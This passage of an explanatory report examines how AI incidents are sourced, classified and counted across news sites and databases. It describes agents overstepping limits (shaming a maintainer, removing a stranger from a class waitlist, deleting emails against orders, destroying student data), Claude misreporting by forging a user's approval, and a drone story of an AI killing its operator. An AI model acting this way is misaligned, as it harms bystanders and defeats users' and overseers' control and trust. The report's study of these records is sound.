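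Daring Fireball's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Benj Edwards* (2026) is one step further from the event, because it mainly quotes Futurism's report, which quotes Fisher's note. The phrase about fabricated quotations therefore appears on all three sites, and also on 404 Media, MediaPost and TheWrap, but it always comes from Fisher. News sites covered the attack itself in much the same way. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, for example, retells the story from Shambaugh's blog.

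Two other commentators had not witnessed the event, but they did their own checking and added details that readers could verify. Willison noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on the agent's GitHub profile, a common sign of OpenClaw, whose users like jokes about crustaceans. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, pointed out that Matplotlib had published a clear policy on generative AI, so the agent's operator could have known the rules. He also estimated from the agent's website that it had been running for four days or less when it wrote the attack.

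404 Media's reporter wrote to Shambaugh and to an address linked to the agent but got no answer from either. The reporter told readers that there was no way to know whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. The operator has since come forward, and the evidence for a real agent is now much better. At the time, though, this was the most accurate description of what outsiders knew, and the reporter had no stake in the dispute.

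### One interested author and one website

Shambaugh said openly that he wrote his first post quickly to establish "a strong counter-narrative" before the agent's version spread. He had good reason to, but a victim defending his reputation is likely to choose the facts and words that help him. In his third post he wrote that Ars Technica's reporter, Edwards, had "used AI to fabricate quotes", which sounds deliberate, whereas Edwards described an accident.

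He also estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This may be true, but the comments a person sees about himself are not a random sample. He didn't explain how he counted, and his blog had no editor to ask him.

No one had to correct Shambaugh's mistakes, either. He added an update when Ars Technica admitted the false quotations, but he left in place his guess that a chatbot had made them up because his website blocks AI programs from reading it. That guess fits poorly with Edwards's explanation, since ChatGPT could hardly have paraphrased a post it never received.

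Readers' comments can correct a mistake that the author leaves in the post. In his third post, Shambaugh reported that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the dispute, which he attributed to safety filters reacting to a sensitive subject. Two readers gave a different explanation for Claude's refusals: people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude stop, much like the text a Wikipedia editor used against TomWikiAssist. Shambaugh didn't change his explanation, so the correction appears only in the comments.

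*Report 6893* (2026) in the AI Incident Database includes a copy of the third post, which could outlast Shambaugh's website. The copy lacks the comments, so anyone who reads only that version will miss the readers' explanation. On 20 March 2026, Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the first post.

The agent's original attack is less securely preserved than Shambaugh's reply, because the anonymous operator has access to the site that hosts it. The agent's GitHub account had become inactive by the time of the fourth post, and Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete it, to preserve the public record.

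## Events listed as AI failures without proof that AI was to blame

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided State v. Smith, an appeal in a murder case, and found that a lawyer's brief cited two cases that don't exist. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked the citations properly and said she couldn't explain how they got there. The judges struck the citations from the brief, along with the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to the court's disciplinary counsel. They didn't decide where the citations had come from, and didn't need to, because lawyers must check their citations whether or not they use AI.

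The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in its LLM Production Incident Tracker, a list of 48 failures of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) compared the listing with the court's opinion and the tracker's published rules.

| Source | On whether AI was involved |
|---|---|
| The lawyer | "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section |
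| The court's opinion | No finding on how the citations originated |
| The tracker's summary | Reports the lawyer's denial accurately |
| The tracker's "AI system" column | Generative artificial intelligence |
| The tracker's rules | Exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin |

Under its own rules, Axis should have left the case out. Newsroom America got no reply from the company and could not tell whether a person or a program had made the mistake. Axis may already have been correcting the listing, since the page's menu gave a total of 47 instead of 48.

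Axis describes two automatic screening steps. A rule looks for certain text, and a language model must produce an exact quotation from the document. Editors can also enter records by hand. The lawyer's denial could pass both automatic steps because it contains the words "generative artificial intelligence". A program searching for that phrase would find it, and a model could quote the sentence exactly. Whether this happened is a guess, but the process allows it. An exact quotation proves only that the words are in the document, so somebody still has to check that they support the label.

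The person or software that classified the case seems to have inferred from the invented citation that a chatbot was involved. Chatbots are well known for inventing citations, so this is some evidence, and the lawyer's denial doesn't prove the opposite. The denial is also fairly narrow, because a person can write every word of a passage and still take a citation from an AI search tool or someone else's brief. The court made no finding that either had happened.

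### The Air Force drone story

State v. Smith did involve false citations, and only their cause was in doubt. A story that spread in 2023 about a US Air Force drone described an event that never happened.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023 by the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body. According to PolitiFact, the conference highlights on the society's website included his account of a simulated test. In his account, an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone had been trained to treat destroying the sites as the preferred result, so when the operator refused a strike, it killed the operator. Its trainers then penalised it for that, so it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate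 with it.

The story reached the public through a screenshot of the society's summary. Full Fact traced a widely shared tweet back to that page in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. News sites picked up the story, and the Air Force denied it on the evening of 1 June. Ann Stefanek, a spokesperson, called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. On 2 June the society wrote on its website that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke".

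The official explanations don't quite agree. In Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed*, the Air Force says the remarks "were taken out of context" and were only an anecdote. That blames the audience, whereas Hamilton blamed himself. His version fits the evidence better, because the society's summary quoted him as saying "We trained the system", which is hard to read as a hypothetical in any context. Under both explanations, the Air Force had run no such test. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, so the story describes at most a hazard.

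In the first days, the evidence for the event looked excellent because a named colonel had spoken about his own field and a respected society had published his words. The reporters who repeated the story quoted people accurately, but they mistakenly treated one man's account of a test as confirmation that it had taken place, without first asking the Air Force.

The pages that remain online make the correction easy or hard to find:

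- Full Fact, Fox News and Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* have it in the headline.
- Task & Purpose has the denial in the article, under a headline that repeats the original claim.
- The War Zone kept its original account and added the correction as an update. The article's web address still includes the words "went full terminator in air force test".
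- The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI*, an entry in a public database, includes both the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's retraction. Its title introduces a new mistake, since Hamilton had described a drone that learned by gaining and losing points, which isn't generative AI.

A later article by Stratton and Kehrt in The War Horse, a military news site, also first narrates the killing as if it had happened, then reports that the Air Force denied it. The article is accurate as a whole, but someone who copied only the first part into a database would create a false record that cites a real article.

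### How one source comes to look like several

Small mistakes in the coverage of the drone story show that fewer reporters looked into it than the number of outlets suggests. Jalopnik and Gizmodo Australia share a long passage word for word, including a grammatical slip ("This example […] mean that"). Task & Purpose and The War Zone both call the conference's host the Royal Aerospace Society, which is not its name. Two writers could make that mistake separately, but copying is at least as likely.

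The credits are also confusing, because Jalopnik attributes the society's statement to Motherboard and Mezha attributes it to Vice. Motherboard was Vice's technology section, so both pages rely on the same newsroom, which had received one email from the society. All these articles draw on only three original sources: Hamilton's talk, the Air Force's denial and the society's correction, which also came from Hamilton.

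Databases also copy records from one another. The website *Safety Incidents*, which sorts records by company and severity, takes its data from the AI Incident Database (AIID), as does the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker. A researcher could therefore find all three agreeing because of one mistake by an AIID editor. If AIID editors later withdrew the record, the event could remain in the other two until somebody updated them.

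Copying can also add errors. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that language models occasionally make up details when they classify incidents, and tend to give severity scores in a narrow range. A false detail in the MIT tracker may therefore not appear in the AIID record or any news report.

Even the exposure of Axis's mistake could be counted twice, because the New Zealand site newswire.nz identified the discrepancy and the Newsroom America article is part of a newswire.nz series. To learn how many sources support a claim, a researcher has to trace each page back to somebody who witnessed the event or examined the evidence, then count those people. This is slow, and impossible when a page doesn't name its source.

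### Grading the evidence

One remedy is to put the strength of the evidence into the data. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers used or may have used AI, has three grades:

- Confirmed: the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has direct evidence. This could be the AI company's usage logs, the attacker's instructions to the model, or malicious software that contacts a language model.
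- Strong: a credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as computer code that looks as if a model wrote it.
- Suspected: AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from a single secondary source or from the attacker's own boasting.

In mid-November 2026 the list had 289 entries going back to January 2023. The site's editors had graded 146 of them confirmed, 110 strong and 33 suspected. A cautious researcher can therefore use only the 146 confirmed attacks, and one who accepts expert inference can add those graded strong, for a total of 256. Without the grades, both would have to use all 289 or read every entry.

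Similar-sounding events can have different grades. A deepfake video call to the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup is graded as confirmed. An attempt to imitate the voice of Ferrari's chief executive is graded as only suspected, and a similar attempt on the advertising company WPP has a grade between the two.

"Confirmed" doesn't mean that several people have checked, however. The site also counts independent publishers, and the results are much less reassuring:

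| Who published the information | Entries |
|---|---|
| Two or more independent publishers | 57 |
| One independent publisher | 201 |
| Known only through an incident database | 31 |

At least 89 of the 146 confirmed entries don't have two publishers, since only 57 entries of any grade do. The definition of "confirmed" allows this because a single statement from an AI company can be enough. Eight of the 14 confirmed attacks from 2024 involve ChatGPT, and OpenAI holds the logs that would show how the attackers used it. Outsiders usually can't inspect such logs, and a company may prefer to publicise the attackers it caught.

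Grading sources by how close they are to the event still makes sense, because one set of logs is better evidence than ten retellings, as the drone story shows. But readers also need the number of publishers, especially for the 31 entries that nobody has traced beyond another database. Any mistakes that database's editors made in those entries would also be in the list. The site's editors say they have probably made some mistakes and missed some attacks.

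The definitions were written for cyberattacks, but they work quite well for other events, such as two cases on the AI Incident Database (AIID) page *AI research tool developers*. In Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines, a federal appeals court punished a lawyer over false citations that it traced to ChatGPT. The other case is a report by the accounting firm KPMG. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI writing, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately matched their sources. The pattern suggested the use of an AI research tool, but the AIID's editors note that AI's involvement is unconfirmed.

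| Event | Evidence that AI was involved | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines | A court identified ChatGPT | Confirmed |
| KPMG report | A detection company's inference from bad citations | Strong at best |
| State v. Smith | The symptom alone, against the lawyer's denial | Suspected at best |
| Air Force drone | A retracted account of a test that nobody ran | None; it should not be listed |

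Grades describe how sure someone is that AI played a part in a real event, so they would not solve the problem with the drone story. The editor first has to establish that the event happened.

### Listing allegations or waiting for proof

Editors without a grading system can list an alleged AI failure in cautious words, as the AIID's editors do, or wait until someone proves that AI was involved, as Axis's rules require.

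Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs that cite nonexistent cases, and AI produced the false citations in 90 of them. The lawyers behind 30 of those 90 briefs falsely deny using AI, and the lawyers behind the other ten truthfully deny it. An editor who lists all 40 briefs with denials as AI failures mislabels ten, and an editor who leaves out all 40 misses 30 real failures. Nobody knows the true proportions, but both policies produce errors as long as most invented citations come from AI and some users deny it.

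Listing a case in cautious terms is quick and preserves it while the evidence is still available. The wording can also show exactly which part is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's title for Incident 1571, about immigration lawyers in California, includes "Probable Hallucinations", so readers know that the AI's role is the uncertain part.

The AIID counts KPMG's report as one incident, just like a case in which a court identified ChatGPT. A researcher who downloads the table and counts rows will not see the word "unconfirmed", because it appears only in the text of the entry. The caution can also be missing from headlines. An October 2026 entry in the OECD's monitor describes a 19-year-old in Bulgaria whom police arrested for "allegedly" using AI in cyberattacks, but its title begins "AI-Enabled Cyberattacks", with no qualification. For a person or company that did not use AI, such a listing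 is a public accusation that may last for years.

Waiting for proof avoids most of these false accusations, but it leaves out a great deal. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) mentions researchers' estimate of more than 1,000 cases, while Axis had 48 entries. The two figures probably cover different kinds of event, so the gap doesn't measure what Axis missed. Another strict collection, Francis's *AI Prototype-to-Production Failure Database 2026* (2026), lists only 14 verified failures, drawn from court decisions, regulators, companies' own accounts, research and investigative journalism. An engineer can learn from these records but can't use them to tell how common a failure is.

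In many cases, no one will ever prove that AI was to blame. Judges can punish a lawyer for a false citation without asking what produced it, as they did in State v. Smith. Requiring proof also favors firms that say nothing, because they may stay off the list. Sullivan & Cromwell's case qualifies easily because the firm admitted that AI was behind some of its errors.

Nine months earlier, the same court, the Nebraska Supreme Court, had dealt with a similar brief in a divorce case, *Prososki v. Regan*. The judges attributed the claim of AI use to the opposing party, and elsewhere called the brief "potentially AI-generated". The headline of Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) omitted "potentially". According to Divorce.law, which cites the Omaha television station WOWT, the lawyer first denied using AI and later admitted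 it in an affidavit. If that is right, an editor who trusted the denial would have left out a real AI failure.

The best record of the case is Legal AI Governance's entry for *Prososki v. Regan* in a tracker of court sanctions. Its "AI tool" field says that the lawyer denied using AI and that the other side alleged it. Axis's entry for *State v. Smith* mentions the denial in the summary but lists "generative artificial intelligence" in the column that people would count. Recording the dispute in that column, preferably with a grade, lets an editor list a case early without overstating what is known. Someone still has to keep the entry current, though, and the field for *Prososki v. Regan* doesn't mention the lawyer's reported admission.

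## Counting chatbot self-harm cases in two databases

Even if every entry in a database is true, the number of entries may be a poor guide to how often a harm occurs. Mengesha and colleagues tested this on conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and whether that number rose between 2024 and 2025.

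The researchers searched the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, for chatbot self-harm cases. They also made a separate estimate from usage figures, many of them OpenAI's. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries in the AIID, while their estimate was about four million conversations.

### How AIM sorts the news

The OECD's software has added entries to AIM in these steps since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, which supplies AIM's news, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. AIM takes the clusters tagged with subjects such as machine learning or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day.
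2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards clusters that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then sort each article in a cluster, and the most common label wins. If they label two of an incident's three articles as hazards, the whole event becomes a hazard.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and tags from three articles by different outlets.
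5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

OpenAI's models therefore determine whether news about ChatGPT counts as an incident. There is no evidence that they are biased towards OpenAI, but the OECD's description of the method gives no error rates. A similar news classifier, described in *RiskNet* (2026), was right for 90% of the reports it labelled as AI risk events, but it missed 24% of the reports that deserved the label.

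AIM's software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. This is a serious problem for deaths linked to chatbots, because a family may sue months after a death and the case may be in the news for years. The two AIM entries on Adam Raine's death are eight months apart. The fifth step is meant to catch such repeats, but it sometimes misses even those from the same day. AIM lists two entries dated 4 December 2026 about the same fall in Bitcoin's price, set off by investors' fears of AI code-breaking.

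The same list has other doubtful entries. In Taiwan, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer who had used AI-generated photos. AIM's model labelled this an incident and described the harm as "narrowly averted", but the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Another entry counts as one incident but covers AI-enabled fraud across all of Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. The list also includes an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction, which counts as one hazard.

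In spring 2026 AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had about six times as many incidents as the AIID, which had 1,460, though duplicates and general stories account for some of the difference.

AIM's totals from different years aren't comparable either, because until November 2024 it used an older kind of language model to find sentences describing an AI incident. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, this model found 90% of the incidents in a test, and 89% of the sentences it flagged did describe incidents. But 72% of the test examples were incidents, a far higher share than in ordinary news, so false alarms were probably more common in practice. A companion model identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time.

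Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), researchers in Slovenia who helped build AIM, gave an example of a false match in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*. They searched AIM for incidents in Slovenia and got two results. One was about Microsoft's carbon emissions and appeared because an article had compared the company's electricity use with Slovenia's.

They also gave AIM's total at the end of August 2024, which was 12,883 incidents and hazards. By spring 2026 the total was 14,530, an apparent increase of only 1,647 in about 20 months. Yet AIM grew from about 18,935 entries around 10 November 2026 to about 19,660 on 5 December, or 29 a day. The most likely explanation is that the OECD removed thousands of older entries when it began re-sorting them with the new method. If so, the difference between the 2024 total and the spring 2026 total mostly reflects those removals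 rather than the growth in AI incidents.

### What the two databases contained

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID by giving a language model each entry's title, description and named parties. They used the model to classify whether the entry matched their question, then to estimate a range for the number of harmful conversations it represented. AIM limits downloads to 100 results at a time, so they combined several batches of American entries about chatbots or AI-generated content that involved death, injury or psychological harm. They then removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of one event.

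| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations estimated from AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Individual cases in AIM after the clean-up | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

A researcher could therefore use the same two databases to report that the problem had tripled, grown almost tenfold or grown 55,000-fold. The clean-up changed AIM's count the most, reducing 77 entries for 2025 to three cases involving four instances of harm.

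Both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases, but the numbers are too small to prove much. If nothing had changed and each case was equally likely to fall in either year, AIM's four cases would still split at least three to one in favour of 2025 about 31% of the time. The AIID's eight cases would split at least six to two in favour of 2025 about 14% of the time.

The enormous AIID estimate for 2025 comes from the way the model handled composite entries. Of the 12 matches, six were about individual people and three were about safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. The other three were composites:

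- a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI
- OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts
- an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide

The model had to assign a number to each entry, and the program added the numbers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the entries about OpenAI's statement and the chatbot characters account for nearly all of the increase. The total ranges from close to 10,000 to close to 110,000, and such round figures suggest that the model's numbers were guesses.

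OpenAI's statement shouldn't have added to the harm count. A user who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts risks getting a bad answer, but may get a good one. The model seems to have counted people who could have been harmed as if they had been. The safety tests are also a poor fit, because a tester posing as a distressed user isn't seeking support.

Mengesha and colleagues checked their model against four human raters, using a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The model's agreement with the humans about which chatbot entries matched averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the humans themselves. But they didn't report agreement on the number of harmful conversations per entry, where the model erred most.

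They also broke their own rule against drawing conclusions from a database with fewer than three matches in either year. The AIID had only two for 2024, but they still cited the database counts as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

The counts for 2025 were also incomplete. For example, the article that Wikipedia's editors cite for the Alabama woman's death that year appeared only after the study was finished. Late reports like this will raise the 2025 count.

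### From counts to a rate

A rate is a count divided by exposure, which here means the number of conversations in which a chatbot could have given a harmful answer. Without that division, people can easily turn a count into a claim about danger. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AIID blog post which stated that deepfake fraud "is now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed it to a study.

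According to AIM's front page, AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would also fall if journalists wrote more about new products, so it doesn't measure safety.

Nobody outside the companies can count conversations about self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
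2. They scaled this up to cover all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent.
4. They multiplied by the share of bad answers, which they estimated from OpenAI's test results: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

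Adding up the months gave these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Exposure (all such conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased, but total conversations increased faster, so the chance of a harmful answer fell by almost half. The paper inverts the fraction in this calculation, printing it as "3/1.7 = 0.55". Three divided by 1.7 is about 1.76, which would mean that chatbots had become more dangerous. The correct fraction is 1.7/3, and the paper still correctly concludes that the chance fell.

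The yearly totals don't show what happened within 2025. Under the study's assumptions, there were about 30,600 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,200 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number rose until the summer of 2025, then fell back to roughly its January 2024 level, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year.

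They place each harm in one of four categories. A harm is "escalating" if exposure and the rate are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but the rate is falling. If exposure is falling, the harm is "concentrating" when the rate is rising and "receding" when it isn't. They classify chatbot self-harm as mitigating and give that category a weight of 58.6%.

To get the weight, they assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. They then had a program draw random values, mostly within those ranges. By their formulas, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. They count only the difference, roughly 68%, as classifiable and divide it between the two categories in proportion to those shares. This makes the weight 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% "unclassifiable".

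The ranges were rough guesses, so the 58.6% is not a measured probability. The program also drew harm and exposure separately, although Mengesha and colleagues had calculated harm from exposure. If they had overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high and the rate would hardly change. Most of the real uncertainty is in the share of bad answers, and the result depends on that share. The rate of 0.60 for 2024 is the 60% they assumed in the fourth step.

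Self-driving cars are an easier case because American regulators collect crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Their weight for "mitigating" was 91%.

### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot because no other large company had published comparable ones. This is risky, given several warnings in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

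OpenAI deliberately chose difficult test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. It states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use. The estimates of 2.4 million and four million harmful conversations are therefore probably much too high. OpenAI also counted any answer that didn't fully meet its standards as a failure, which could include one that discouraged self-harm but fell short in some other way. The clinicians who judged answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

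The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The study assumes that bad answers fell from 60% to 8%, a drop of 87%. But clinicians who compared the October 2025 model with GPT-4o, the older model behind ChatGPT, found only 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. A 52% drop from 60% would leave about 29%. The rate would still have fallen in 2025, but by less than the study estimates.

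OpenAI measured the 0.15% figure in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month back to January 2024. The figure is a share of users, so someone who had several such conversations in a week counts only once. OpenAI cautions that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result significantly.

Other chatbots may not have improved as ChatGPT did. If they accounted for a third of the conversations in 2025 and still gave bad answers 60% of the time, the overall rate would be about 42% instead of 33%. The rate would therefore still have fallen even if other companies hadn't matched OpenAI. But an average could hide a worsening problem among teenagers, who are prominent in the best-known cases and often use character chatbots designed to agree with them.

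OpenAI also had a reason to present its progress favourably, since it published the figures in October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it. Outsiders can't check the figures against the conversations.

### When a count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues defend incident databases partly by arguing that the true amount of harm can't be smaller than the amount recorded. They say so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum.

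This is true if every entry describes a separate, real event that fits the question. AIM's 77 matches do not meet that condition. If there had been 20 real cases in 2025, the raw count would have been almost four times the true number, while the cleaned count of three would have been a valid minimum.

False entries cause the same failure. The Air Force drone story would have added a death to any database that accepted it, although no one died. In the chatbot cases, many details come from undecided lawsuits. If a court found that a chatbot's answer didn't cause a death, the entry might still fit the study's question, because the chat log could confirm that the answer was harmful. But if the log showed that the chatbot had tried to help, the entry would have to be removed from the count.

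A model's guess about a composite entry isn't a minimum either. A similar problem arose with deepfake investment scams, for which the study found 21 matching AIID entries in 2025. The model estimated that these represented between 23 and 970,166 victims. The lower figure may be a sound minimum, but the upper one includes people whom nobody has identified.

A lower bound is also more certain to hold, but less informative, the further it is below the true figure. The six individual cases in the AIID are certainly fewer than the estimated four million harmful conversations, and would be even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, so the AIID count had practically no effect on the study's result. Mengesha and colleagues concede that this is usually the case at current levels of reporting.

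Two lower bounds also don't establish a trend. If at least two people came to harm in 2024 and at least six in 2025, the true numbers could still be 1,000 and 500.

### When biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues also argue that biases cancel out in a comparison between years if they stay the same. The argument is easiest to see as a formula:

growth in the count = growth in harm × growth in the share of harm recorded

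If a database records one case in 500 every year, its count is far too low, but the last term is 1 and so it grows exactly as fast as the harm. The same reasoning applies to the estimate based on OpenAI's tests. If the difficult test questions inflated the rate of bad answers tenfold in both years, the true rates would be 0.06 and 0.033, and the rate would still have fallen by almost half.

That defence fails if OpenAI's models improved more on test questions than in real conversations, which can happen when a company trains a model on examples similar to the test questions. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory answers fell by 65% in real use, which is some evidence against this, but that estimate also came from the company's own detection system.

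The share of cases recorded in the databases almost certainly changed between 2024 and 2025. Suppose there were 1,000 cases in each year. If journalists and editors recorded two in 2024 and six in 2025 because lawsuits had made the subject newsworthy, the count would triple with no increase in harm. News coverage can also fall once a subject becomes routine. If the number of cases doubled while the chance of a news report halved, the count would stay the same.

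Daniel Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted AIM's stories into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some came and went. Because the bias from media coverage differs between subjects and changes over time, it won't cancel out.

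The argument also holds only if the way of measuring stays the same, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. AIM changed its method in November 2024, near the end of the first year they compared. The OECD is re-sorting older entries by the new method, but until it finishes, a difference between 2024 and 2025 could come from the change in software.

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct AIID counts for changing biases. Their models adjusted for exposure and for reporting delays, which averaged 170 days for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, they also used Google searches to measure public attention. They concluded that such models were inadequate on their own and that experts should use them as an aid in judging whether a type of incident is becoming more common. Three of the researchers, including the AIID's director Sean McGregor, also worked on the chatbot study.

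For a broader comparison aimed at insurers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, combined AIID incidents, lawsuits and company disclosures into one index and divided it by an index of AI use. The ratio fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025, which agrees with the chatbot study's finding that harm per use is falling. But they suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of failures because individual incidents attract less coverage. If so, the AIID part of their ratio would fall even if AI systems had become no safer.

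## Harms that news-based records miss

In 2026 an AI agent working for an Australian gym member removed another person from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give its user the place. The user apparently didn't know. The agent later apologised but couldn't put the other person back, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Few editors would run that as a news story, and the person who lost the place may never have found out why.

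A harm can be missing from a news-based database because nobody noticed it, the people who noticed kept it private, or somebody published it where the database's editors or software didn't look. A wider search finds only the published cases. Somebody who knows about a private case has to disclose it, and somebody has to look for unnoticed harms without waiting for a complaint.

### How the Loss of Control Observatory collects cases

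The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with money from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its researchers wanted a source other than the press, because reporters have little reason to cover a coding program that deletes a stranger's files. They search X, formerly Twitter, for posts in which users show what an AI system did. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how they handled posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

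1. Search. Software collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. There were 3,391,950 of them.
2. Filtering. A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant, such as advertising. It had instructions to keep anything doubtful, and 183,420 posts remained.
3. Scoring. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which an ordinary mistake is the less likely explanation. The researchers left out experiments, and 895 posts scored 5 or more.
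4. Merging. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared stories by hand. This left 698 incidents.

They were looking for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its user or developer didn't intend. They also counted related behaviour that wasn't secret, such as ignoring an instruction. In one case an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, then said the user had sent it.

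The model gave 516 of the 698 incidents a 5, the lowest qualifying score, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was somewhat doubtful. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. Only one incident, MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9. Shambaugh put the odds that the agent had acted without its operator's approval at only 75%.

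To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.70 out of a possible 1. The researchers also tried nine language models on the same posts. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' joint ratings, at 0.77, and was the most consistent when it scored the posts again. That is a decent result, though choosing the best of nine models on so few posts slightly inflates the top score.

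A test on 52 selected posts can't show how often the model wrongly accepts a post. This matters because qualifying cases are so rare that about 99.5% of posts scored below 5. If the model had wrongly accepted one in 500 of the unsuitable posts, about 365 of the 895 would have been mistakes. The researchers concentrated their reading on high-scoring incidents and behaviour that particularly interested them, so they may not have read many of the borderline cases.

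Some posts may also be fake. Screenshots are easy to doctor, although links to shared conversations are hard to forge. The model had instructions to mark down jokes and promotional posts, but this helps only with careless forgeries.

Even an authentic transcript may show incompetence rather than scheming. In one of the most damaging cases, a coding agent destroyed a system holding two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that agents may have caused this kind of loss because they misunderstood an instruction or failed to foresee the result. Whatever the cause, the loss would belong in a database of harm, even if it didn't belong in a study of scheming.

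### What the rise in cases means

The first two counts in this table come from the original study. The Centre published newer figures on 28 August 2026, and the last three counts come from *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
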